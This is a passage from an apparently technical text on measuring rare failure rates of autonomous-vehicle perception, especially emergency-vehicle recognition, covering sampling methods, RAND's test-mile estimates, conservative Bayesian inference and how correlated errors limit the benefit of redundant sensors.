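Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the search finds 90% of the easy encounters but only 30% of the failures, which tend to be dark or distant. The measured rate is then 0.34%. Searching with the output of the network under test is the worst choice, because ambulances it never recognised do not turn up and the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate is. Dispatch records are a better starting point because they do not depend on camera footage.

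**Stratified sampling** divides the encounters into groups, such as day and night, and takes a separate sample from each. The overall rate is

p = W_1 × p_1 + W_2 × p_2 + …

where W is each group's share of real encounters and p is the failure rate in it. Berk and colleagues use the same sum for sun, rain, snow and cloud, but they make the test drive match the weather of the region, so that only 5% of the hours fall in snow. Reweighting removes that restriction. Testers can take more labels from the difficult groups and correct for it afterwards, and for a new region they only have to change the weights, provided that snow in one place is as difficult as snow in another.

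The most efficient plan samples each group in proportion to W × √(p(1 − p)), where W is the group's share of encounters and p is its failure rate. This requires a rough idea of the failure rates beforehand. Suppose a fifth of encounters happen at night and 2% of those fail, against 0.1% by day. The plan then takes slightly more than half of its labels from night encounters, and it needs about 40% fewer labels than a simple random sample for the same precision.

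Oversampling hard cases is a good way to measure an error rate that is clearly above zero, but a poor way to show that a rate is tiny. If the system makes no errors in 1,000 encounters sampled in their natural proportions, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3%. If 525 of the 1,000 are instead at night, only 475 are left for daytime, which makes up 80% of real encounters. All the undetected failures could be in the daytime, so the upper bound on the overall rate rises to 0.5%.

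**Active testing** applies the same idea to individual encounters. A program picks encounter i with a probability q_i that is higher when a failure seems likely, for example because two networks disagree about the vehicle. People label the n encounters picked from a pool of N, and each failure then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

p = (1/n) × sum of y_i / (N × q_i)

where y_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as every encounter has some chance of selection. (Importance sampling in simulation rests on the same weighting.)

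Suppose a pool of 10,000 encounters contains 50 failures, and two networks disagree on 500 encounters that include 40 of those failures. If half of 1,000 labels go to those 500 encounters, the estimate is about as precise as one from 2,200 random labels. But each failure found among the other 9,500 encounters, where both networks made high-confidence predictions, counts 19 times as much in the estimate as one found among the 500. In 59% of such tests, the labelled sample includes none of these high-confidence failures, and the estimate comes out near 0.4% instead of 0.5%.

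**Prediction-powered inference** combines a few human labels with a great many automatic ones. A large network that runs offline, with no time limit and with access to later frames, judges whether the car's system failed in each of N encounters. People check a random n of them. Writing f_i for the automatic verdict and y_i for the human one,

p = average of f_i over all N + average of (y_i − f_i) over the n that people checked

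The second term corrects the automatic labeller's bias. Suppose the labeller gives a failure rate of 0.6% over 100,000 encounters. In a sample of 2,000 that people also label, it labels 12 as failures and they label 10, with 9 in common. The correction is −2 in 2,000, or −0.1 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.5%. Its standard error is 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.16 from the 2,000 human labels alone. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 4,700 of them.

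The gain disappears if the automatic labeller makes mistakes as often as the car does, which is likely when the car is very good. Even if the people find no disagreement in their 2,000 encounters, the automatic labeller may have overlooked failures at a rate of up to 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. Certifying a rate of 1 in 10,000 still requires checking about 30,000 encounters by hand, unless there is other evidence that the automatic labeller is reliable.

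### Estimates without ground truth

Some errors can be found without labels because the system's outputs are inconsistent with each other. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used two kinds of inconsistency to find cars that a camera detector had missed. In the first, a tracker predicts where a detected car will be in the next frame, but the detector finds nothing there. In the second, the detector finds a car in only one image of a stereo pair.

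Many of these contradictions are false alarms, caused by a tracker that has drifted or by a car that one camera cannot see. The researchers trained a classifier to sort them, using features such as the size and position of the box and its overlap with other boxes. They trained it only on images from a video game and tested it on real street images from the KITTI dataset. With the best of three detectors, contradictions between frames identified real errors with an average precision of 0.94 after sorting, compared with 0.87 before. The unsorted contradictions were more reliable signs of error when the detector was better.

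The two methods found mostly different errors. On KITTI, the tracker flagged 1,335 and the stereo comparison 1,509, with 493 in common. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. If the two methods were independent and all their flags correct, there would be about 1,335 × 1,509 / 493, or 4,100, missed detections in total, of which the methods together flagged 2,351. Neither condition holds, so the estimate is only rough. Wrong flags raise it, and errors that both methods miss for the same reason lower it.

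Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that an object the detector never finds produces no contradiction, so their method cannot count it. A fire truck missed in every frame is an example, and this is the most dangerous kind of miss. Their experiments also treated cars, vans and trucks as one class, so they give no misclassification rate. The method is more useful for finding locations to examine. On maps of Oxford, several intersections had about twice the error rate of others that seemed similar.

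Comparing the camera with a different type of sensor can reveal some of its misses, since a lidar may detect a truck that the camera never does. The share of lidar-detected vehicles that the camera misses estimates the camera's miss rate, but only if the two sensors fail independently. If each misses 1% of trucks, and half of the camera's misses are also lidar misses, the comparison gives about 0.5%, half the true rate. Lidar also cannot detect whether a beacon is flashing, so it is little help in checking whether the camera identified an ambulance correctly.

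### When the labels are wrong more often than the system

When failures are rarer than labelling mistakes, most disagreements between the system and the labels are labelling errors. These are easy to fix. If labellers mislabel 1 in 1,000 encounters, a set of 30,000 will contain only about 30 false disagreements, which a second person can review in an afternoon.

Errors are harder to detect when the system and the labeller make the same mistake. If both take an unlit fire truck at night for an ordinary truck, the scoring software records a correct answer or leaves the encounter out of the fire-truck statistics. Reviewing only the disagreements can remove false failures from the count but cannot add hidden ones, so the corrected rate tends to be too low. To find hidden failures, testers have to relabel a random sample of the agreements. The zero-failure bound applies to that sample too, so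 showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 agreements are wrong requires carefully relabelling 30,000 of them without finding an error.

A better remedy is to give the labellers information the car didn't have. A vehicle that is too blurred to identify at 150 metres is usually obvious at 10, so a person who watches the whole approach can label the early frames with confidence. Dispatch records can confirm that an ambulance was on the street at the time. The labellers' mistakes then have different causes from the system's, so they are less likely to coincide.

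### Conditions that an average hides

An upper bound on the error rate applies to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 300 encounters pass without a failure and only 15 of them took place at night with beacons flashing, the bound is 1% for the whole mixture but 18% for those conditions.

The experiments in *PaniCar* show why that combination should be tested separately. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, the University of California, Irvine, and Fujitsu fitted ordinary cars with emergency lights bought online. They filmed the cars with the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including a Tesla Model 3, and ran four widely used detectors on the recordings. In one test, the Tesla's front camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights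 were off, but three of the detectors' scores fell below 0.4 at times while they were on. In the most extreme pair of frames, one detector's score went from 0.98 to 0.03.

The pattern of the lights made a large difference. The team recorded 14 patterns, seven from a blue set of lights and seven from a red and blue set. With the blue lights, one detector still found the car in 90% of frames at the strict confidence threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue lights, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. A lower threshold would recover many of these misses but cause more false alarms elsewhere. Three standard tracking programs, which might have filled the gaps between frames where the car was detected, did not help.

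Darkness was the other factor. A phone five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta filmed ten clips as evening fell. With the lights flashing, the same detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness, so a test drive in daylight would have missed the problem.

The team also collected 243 YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. On the test clips, one unmodified detector had a confidence above 0.5 in only 51% of detections. This rose to 100% after the team added a filter against glare and retrained the detector on night scenes with artificial flashes. A second detector improved from 71% to 95%, and a third only from 47% to 56%.

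These results show that a condition found at almost every night-time emergency can make a camera detector much worse, and that an overall average would not reveal this. They do not give a failure rate for any car on sale, because the detectors were general-purpose models, the team had no access to Tesla's own software, and the experiments left out radar and lidar. The controlled tests also used only a few cars, so thousands of frames amount to very few independent encounters.

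Conditions also affect detection of common classes. Vassilev and colleagues tested five detectors on stop signs, mostly in simulation with some checks against a real test vehicle. Fog and a low sun degraded detection the most, and the effect grew with distance. Each added condition multiplies the number of encounters needed. If an authority wants an error rate below 1 in 1,000 shown separately for each combination of day or night and clear weather or fog, the test needs 12,000 error-free encounters instead of 3,000.

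### Networks that output no class

Some driving systems use a single end-to-end network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path, without first listing objects. These systems produce no object labels to compare with the ground truth, so they have no misclassification rate. Testers can still use the encounter as the unit and count a failure when the system does not yield to an ambulance by a given deadline. The zero-failure bound then applies as before.

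Recorded data loses much of its value when engineers test an end-to-end network instead of a separate classifier. Hoss and colleagues distinguish open-loop tests, which replay recorded sensor data to the software, from closed-loop tests, in which the software's decisions affect what happens next. A classifier needs only open-loop tests, so engineers can run every new version on the same archive of ambulances. An end-to-end network may slow down where the recorded car did not, and from that moment the recording no longer matches what the car's sensors would have captured.

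Developers can train an extra output on the network's internal values to name objects. This provides a label to score, but the planned path may not depend on that label. The network could name an ambulance correctly and fail to yield, or yield without naming it. A more direct check is to replay the same few seconds twice, once as recorded and once with the ambulance's flashing lights edited out. If the planned path is the same both times in a situation that calls for yielding, the network is not using the lights.

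## Why can test miles not demonstrate a very low failure rate?

In 2013, traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they do no worse. If the cars cause no deaths at all, the zero-failure bound gives the answer, with miles in place of encounters:

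ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. This is an optimistic estimate of the testing time needed, because it assumes that nobody dies. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

### Deaths, injuries and crashes

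Kalra and Paddock therefore made two more calculations, which allow for deaths during the test. One estimates how many miles it would take to measure the cars' death rate to within 20%. The other estimates how many it would take to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, if the cars' true death rate is 20% lower. Kalra and Paddock repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes.

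| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

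The precision of a measured failure rate depends only on how many failures the testers count. To measure the death rate with a margin of 20%, they need to count (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

The comparison with human drivers uses the formula

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

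where h is the human death rate per mile and r is the cars' rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of approving cars that are no better than people to 5%. The 0.842 gives cars that really are 20% better an 80% chance of passing. Leaving it out reduces the requirement to 5 billion miles, but the better cars then fail the test half the time. Because the difference h − r is squared, small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. Cars that are only 5% safer than people would need 215 billion miles.

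About 99 people would die over the 11 billion miles, even at the cars' lower rate. Driving that many miles would amount to putting the cars into public service, so the test cannot be done beforehand.

The human benchmark in the formula is also imprecise and changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched the human rate when the test began could be worse than human drivers by the end. The 1.09 includes motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. Without them the benchmark would be lower and the test longer. The benchmark for injuries, however, is too low, because many injuries are missing from the official count. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles, which would shorten the test by a quarter.

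They concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", and this is still true for showing a low death rate before release. But their assumed fleet of 100 cars is out of date, now that Waymo has driven more than 220 million miles without a driver. A large company can easily drive a few million miles, which is enough to show a tolerable injury rate if nobody is hurt.

### Labelling enough frames to test perception alone

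A developer might test the perception system on recorded images rather than wait for deaths. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated how many labelled frames it would take to show directly that perception errors cause few enough deaths. They started from Germany's 2019 rate of 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres and applied a series of factors to it.

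| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate | Frames so far, low | Frames so far, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | | |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | 25 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Statistical confidence | 95% (× 3.0) | 99.99% (× 9.2) | 75 billion | 23 trillion |
| Safety compared with human drivers | 10 times better | 100 times better | 750 billion | 2,300 trillion |
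| Perception's share of the permitted deaths | half (× 2) | a tenth (× 10) | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

The high estimate for the distance per death is ten times the low one because some crashes kill several people and many of the dead did not cause the crash. The frames are spaced as they are because pictures taken less than a metre apart are nearly identical, while safety at one position is weak evidence of safety 10 metres further on. Perception is allotted only some of the permitted deaths because other faults in cars also kill people.

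The highest final estimate is about 15,000 times the lowest. The choice of confidence level accounts for a factor of three, and the rest comes from assumptions that Gottschalk and colleagues call ad hoc. Their figures are best read as showing that even the most generous assumptions lead to an impossible number of frames. At one megabyte per frame, the high estimate comes to 23,000 exabytes, compared with 33,000 for the entire internet in 2019.

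The paper then estimates the cost of labelling. Drawing boxes around the objects in a frame takes about 5 minutes, and outlining everything in it takes up to 90. At wages of 9.19 to 15 euros an hour, labelling a frame costs roughly 0.77 to 22.50 euros. The low estimate for the whole test is 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. The high estimate, for 23,000 trillion frames at 22.50 euros each, is about 518,000 trillion euros, almost 150,000 times that GDP. The paper's table gives this figure, but its text gives 51,800 trillion, which is ten times too low.

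Much of this cost comes from labelling empty road. Gottschalk and colleagues considered labelling only the frames that contain a relevant road user, but decided against it. Fatal accidents involving driver assistance have happened in situations that a person would have thought harmless, so a tester who discards the harmless-looking frames may discard the failures. They hold that a direct measurement of safety should not rest on assumptions without evidence. This position is coherent, but the result is the cost of a test that assumes almost nothing, and no authority requires such a test for human drivers or aircraft.

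A more modest claim costs much less to demonstrate. Counting injuries instead of deaths divides the number of frames by about 127, which lowers the low estimate to 12 billion frames and 9 billion euros. To show only that the system meets the limit for German motorways of one severe miss in 20,000 hours, the developer needs 60,000 hours without one, or 6 million kilometres at 100 km/h. Labelling one frame every 10 metres would mean 600 million frames, at a cost of about 460 million euros at the lowest price per frame.

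### Testing a rare class

Recognising emergency vehicles is easier still to test. Assuming a car meets one every 100 miles, 30,000 encounters take 3 million miles. If the system handles them all without a failure, that shows it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. The fleet of 100 cars would cover the distance in 50 days. If a person needs ten minutes to check each encounter, at 15 euros an hour, checking them all costs 75,000 euros.

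The test is cheap because it counts failures to recognise a vehicle, most of which hurt nobody, and because it ignores the 99 miles in every 100 without an emergency vehicle. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that most driving data contain little information about the rare events that matter, so the amount of data needed grows steeply as those events become rarer. For emergency vehicles the miles grow for two reasons:

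miles needed = 3 / (encounters per mile × failures per encounter to rule out)

Engineers can make encounters with rare objects more frequent by choosing where to drive, but only evidence from outside those test miles can reduce the number of encounters needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

Showing a low failure rate for a narrower category of vehicle or condition takes many more miles. In Aurora's collection, 13.4% of the emergency vehicles were fire vehicles. If that share held on the road, 30,000 encounters with fire vehicles without a failure would take 22 million miles. If a fifth of those encounters happened at night, showing the same rate for fire vehicles at night would take about 110 million miles.

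Three million miles are enough to show that a car recognises emergency vehicles well, but far too few to show that its mistakes almost never kill. Suppose one failure in 100 to recognise an emergency vehicle kills somebody, and an authority allows such failures to cause at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers do. The car may then fail in at most about one encounter in 920,000. Demonstrating this takes 2.75 million encounters without a failure, or 275 million miles, the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for all deaths together.

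### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers did the same arithmetic for aircraft long before anyone applied it to cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failure during a 10-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

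They called a failure rate below one in 10 million hours "ultrareliability". At 25 mph, American drivers have about one death in 3.7 million hours, so a car that matched them would fall just short of ultrareliability, and one ten times safer would reach it. Demonstrating such a rate by testing is still difficult for carmakers, but it is not hopeless as it was for aircraft engineers, because the aircraft target is about 2,700 times stricter than the human death rate on the road and carmakers can build thousands of test cars.

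Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that some systems have to be so reliable that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in them. In a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has only an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one.

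According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Extrapolating from past improvement does not avoid the need for very long tests. In this method, engineers find a fault, fix it, note how much longer the program runs before the next failure, and predict the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. As the experimenters removed faults from one program, its chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target once they had removed 23 faults. But finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing,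 because it would almost never cause a failure. For the other five programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Road tests produce similar trends. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models of this kind to 51 months of data on Waymo's disengagements, which are occasions when a test driver took over from the car. A forecast of disengagements can help a company plan its test programme, but it is weak evidence of safety because it depends on how readily the drivers take over and on an assumption that no future fix will introduce a worse fault.

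Butler and Finelli did find an exception that matters for rare classes. If a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly, a short test can cover centuries of operation. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even the aircraft target would take only 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. The exception fits emergency vehicles better, because a car that meets one every 100 miles at 20 mph goes five hours between encounters, and a computer can replay a recorded encounter in seconds.

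The replay saves computing time but does not reduce the effort of collecting independent encounters. Butler and Finelli also warned that checking whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it, and for a vision system that check is the labelling.

### Counting the evidence from before the road test

All these calculations leave out anything known about a car before its first mile. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for anything so detailed. When a test produces few or no failures, the invented probabilities can determine the result.

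In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". Many priors are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car after the test, and reports that confidence.

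If the test produces no deaths, the least favourable prior has a simple form. It puts the whole 90% on a car that only just meets the goal, and the remaining 10% on a car that is only just too dangerous to approve, since that is the bad car which a test is least likely to expose. Writing p for the death rate to rule out and g for the design goal, the distance needed is

n = (ln(required odds) − ln(prior odds)) / (p − g)

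In the worked case, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and g is a hundredth of that. The assessor starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, and needs 95%, or 19 to 1. The road test therefore only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million.

The Bayesian method requires 206 million fewer miles than RAND's, but the two answer different questions. Only the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this car is at least as safe as a human driver. The saving also depends entirely on the assessor's initial 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, which is a much stronger claim than the test is meant to show. An assessor who began with 95% confidence would need no road test. With 49%, the method would require about as many miles as RAND's, and with 10% it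 would require 476 million.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from verifying the separate safety monitor in many automated cars, which can stop the car if the main software fails. If the monitor is simple and contains no neural network, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They can then look at what fraction of similar systems that passed the same checks later proved free of dangerous faults. Simulated driving without failures would add to the confidence.

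This works better for collisions than for recognising an ambulance. A simple monitor can brake for any solid object in the lane, whatever its class, which gives some grounds for confidence that the car won't hit a parked fire truck. The monitor doesn't help the car pull over for a siren. That depends on the learned classifier, so an assessor should start with a weak prior there.

Data from an earlier model of the car are another possible source of evidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes proposals to use "knowledge from prior vehicle programmes", but argues that even small changes to a system's architecture can alter its behaviour enough to make the old data unrepresentative.

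### When the method asks for more

Conservative inference requires more miles than the RAND calculation whenever the claimed failure rate, p, is close to the design goal, g. In the formula, the required number of miles, n, grows without limit as p approaches g. The method never supports a claim that the car is safer than the goal, however many failure-free miles it drives, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that it could be safer.

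A death during the test greatly increases the number of miles required. The method assumes a lowest possible death rate, since a tyre can burst however good the software is, and Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in 1,000 trillion miles. After a death, the least favourable prior is one that puts the whole 90% on the floor rate. A car with that rate would almost never kill anybody, so the death is strong evidence that the tested car is one of the dangerous ones. In the worked case, their formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles with no second death, compared with 69 million if nobody had died. The ordinary bound for one failure requires 435 million.

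The size of that increase depends on the floor, which nobody can measure at such low rates. Raising the floor to one death in a trillion miles would reduce the requirement from 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million. An authority that uses the method should therefore ask for evidence about the floor as well as the goal.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a case with 43 deaths and a claim of at most 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The method required 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. They cite RAND's figure of 5 billion miles alongside this, but the two are not comparable because RAND's figure is for a weaker claim. RAND's test shows that a car with a true rate of 0.872 has a rate below 1.09, not that its rate is at most 0.872.

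The defense of the larger numbers is that they serve public safety. This is reasonable for a car whose makers promised it would be a hundred times safer than human drivers, because a death early in the test is good evidence that the promise was wrong.

### The car and the roads have to stay the same

Estimating a failure rate from any count of miles or encounters means assuming that future driving will resemble the test and that the system will not change. The formulas give each mile the same chance of failure, independent of the miles before it. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation for a finished car in stable conditions, but acknowledge that companies usually update their cars during testing.

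A change in conditions can invalidate a test result. Suppose a system fails to recognise 1 emergency vehicle in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night, and only 5% of the test encounters happen at night. Its average failure rate in the test is about 0.6 in 10,000, below a limit of 1 in 10,000, and it has a 17% chance of passing the test by completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the company then runs a service in which 40% of encounters happen at night, the rate rises to about 4 in 10,000, so a system that passed the test would fail four times as often as the limit allows. Driving more test miles with the same mixture of day and night would not correct this.

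Conservative inference can allow for some doubt about whether earlier test results still apply. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough for the worked case, and its maker wants to operate in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, no further testing is necessary. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million miles without a death in the second city, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million required in the first city because the assessor had strong grounds to expect the car to be safe there, but has only a comparison with the first city to rely on for the second.

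A longer clean record in the first city can eventually increase the number of miles the car needs in the second. Once the record is so good that it is hard to believe, the least favourable explanation is that the car is nearly perfect only in that city, and ruling this out takes more miles in the second city. The same calculation applies if the company changes the software instead of the city.

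## Do redundant sensors and networks reduce the testing needed?

A developer can also reduce the test miles needed by building the car so that it misses an object only if two parts fail at once. Suppose a car has two perception channels, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar, and either can detect a fire truck by itself. If each channel misses one truck in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same truck once in a million encounters.

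Directly showing a failure rate below 1 in a million takes 3 million encounters without a failure. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of two channels takes about 3,700, slightly more than the usual 3,000 because the two tests share the permitted 5% chance of error. Both channels can be tested on the same recordings, so at one emergency vehicle per 100 miles, the distance needed falls from 300 million miles to 370,000.

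Mobileye has built its automated driving system around redundancy. One channel uses only cameras and the other uses radar and lidar, and the company claims that it can validate each separately with far less driving than the whole system would need. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* that only redundant sensors can meet the safety requirements on perception, but that it is hard to specify how much redundancy a car needs.

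Two sensors are redundant only if they do the same job. Berk and colleagues call a camera that classifies objects and a radar that locates them "complementary", because neither can replace the other. Camera, lidar and radar can all detect a large object blocking the lane, so they are redundant for avoiding a collision with a fire truck. To recognise that the truck is responding to an emergency, the camera's backup would have to be a microphone, which doesn't help once the crew has parked and switched off the siren.

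### What correlation does to the saving

If the channels' failures are correlated, Gottschalk and colleagues show that

rate at which both fail ≈ ρ × p + p²

where p is the failure rate of each channel and ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0 means that the failures are independent, and 1 means that the channels always fail together. When p is small, ρ is close to the probability that the second channel fails on an object that the first has missed.

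| Correlation | Joint failures per million, if each channel fails 1 in 1,000 | Rate each channel needs for 1 joint failure per million | Clean encounters to show that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1 in 10,100 | 37,000 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 1 in 250,000 | 920,000 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 1 in 600,000 | 2.2 million |

A correlation of 0.01 between the channels' misses makes joint failures 11 times as common as they would be with independent channels, though a correlation that small is negligible in most statistical work. At 0.6, the second channel catches only 40% of the objects the first one misses, and testing the channels separately saves little compared with testing the whole system.

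Berk and colleagues considered a similar case in which three identical sensors take a majority vote, so the system fails when at least two of them do. They set a limit of one perception error in 10 million hours. If the sensors are independent, each needs 40 hours of error-free testing. If they always fail together, each needs 19.2 million hours, the same as a single sensor. At a correlation of 0.0001, each needs 5,900 hours. The study assumed these correlations and did not measure any real sensors.

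### Frames, kilometres and encounters

The 40 hours also depend on what counts as failing together. Berk and colleagues treat each 0.05-second measurement cycle as a separate trial, so two sensors fail together only if they err in the same cycle. If a typical error lasts 5 seconds, a 5-second trial is more realistic and raises the 40 hours to about 390.

The calculation by Gottschalk and colleagues has a related problem. Their lowest figure for a direct test is 1.5 trillion labelled frames, and they estimate that two independent channels would divide this by 28,712, leaving 52 million. But they derived that factor from a failure probability per kilometre and applied it to a count of frames. At one frame every 10 metres, a kilometre contains 100 frames. Using the probability per frame throughout raises the factor to about 287,000 and reduces the test to 5.2 million frames.

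Dividing the same road into shorter segments therefore seems to make the proof ten times easier, with no new evidence about the car. The gain comes from the stronger assumption that a failure lasts for a single frame, so two channels that fail in the same kilometre almost always fail in different places. For emergency vehicles, the encounter is again the better unit.

Even a weak correlation removes most of the saving in either unit. At a correlation of 0.01, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that 37 billion frames would be needed, which would cost at least 28 billion euros to label at their lowest price.

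### Networks that make the same mistakes

To measure how strongly the errors of real networks are correlated, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks on two standard collections of small images: EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, which contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training images, the same architecture and the same method of setting their initial values, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

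| Images | What the two networks shared | Correlation of errors | Average accuracy | Both wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Data, architecture and initial method | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| EMNIST | None of these | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR10 | Data, architecture and initial method | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| CIFAR10 | None of these | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Changing the architecture or the initial values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation, but the networks were also less accurate. The last column, calculated from the correlation and accuracy, shows that the more varied pairs were no better protected against joint errors, and on CIFAR10 they were worse. It is unclear why accuracy fell, because, according to the paper, every network had half of the training images, whether or not its partner had the same half.

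The researchers then tried to make the errors less correlated. They trained two networks together and penalised each for assigning a high probability to a wrong answer that the other had given. With the strongest penalty, the correlation on letters fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty worked better, lowering the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%.

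Adding more networks helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Five networks with independent errors, each wrong on 7.5% of letters, would all be wrong together on about one letter in 400,000. Five ordinary networks were all wrong together on about 4 letters in 100.

Giving each network a different view of the same object lowered the correlation between their errors further, to about 0.25 on average. In this experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with roughly 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that, with correlations like those in their experiments, redundancy would reduce the required test data by a factor of ten at most.

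These were small networks on easy tasks, and the paper warns that the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Still, the results make independence a poor default assumption, particularly for two networks that process the same camera image. Both networks are affected by the same glare and blocked view, and their training data may lack the same objects, such as a particular type of fire truck.

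The correlation was highest when the networks were most confident. The researchers sorted the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For the most varied pairs of networks, tested on images of letters, the correlation was at least 0.98 in the four most confident groups and 0.27 in the least confident group. A car therefore cannot rely on disagreement between its networks to reveal a confident mistake.

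Wrong labels may explain part of this pattern, because two networks that correctly read a mislabelled letter both count as wrong. The effect can be large when real failures are rare. If two channels fail independently on 1 in 1,000 objects, and the labels are wrong for another 1 in 1,000, the measured correlation will be about 0.5, although the true one is zero. Anyone who measures correlation has to check the joint failures by hand before drawing conclusions.

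### Why independence is as hard to prove as safety

Because ρ is nearly the probability that the second channel fails where the first has failed, the most direct evidence is the second channel's record on objects the first one missed. By the zero-failure bound, showing that this probability is below 0.01 requires 300 objects that the first channel missed and the second detected, with no object missed by both. If the first channel misses one object in 1,000, collecting 300 misses takes 300,000 encounters.

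To support a claim of one joint failure in a million encounters, the probability that the second channel misses an object the first has missed must be about 0.001. Showing that takes 3,000 misses by the first channel, or 3 million encounters. A direct test of the whole system needs the same number of encounters, because both tests count the same event, an object that both channels miss.

Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a standard approximation for the uncertainty of a measured correlation:

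encounters needed ≈ z² / permitted rate of joint failure

At 95% confidence, z² is about 2.7, so a limit of 1 in a million requires 2.7 million encounters. Even that many would only show that the correlation is below 0.001, and at that value the joint failure rate is 2 in a million. The approximation also greatly underestimates the number of encounters needed for weaker claims about rare failures. For example, it gives only 27,000 encounters to show a correlation below 0.01, but those would contain about 27 misses by the first channel, too few to rule out a 10% chance that the second channel fails on the same objects.

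A large fleet can collect the evidence for a moderate claim. If it encounters 10,000 emergency vehicles a week, a channel that misses one in 1,000 produces ten misses a week. Collecting 300 misses takes 30 weeks. Collecting 3,000 takes almost six years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout. The developer also needs dispatch records or a similar source to find the emergency vehicles that both channels missed.

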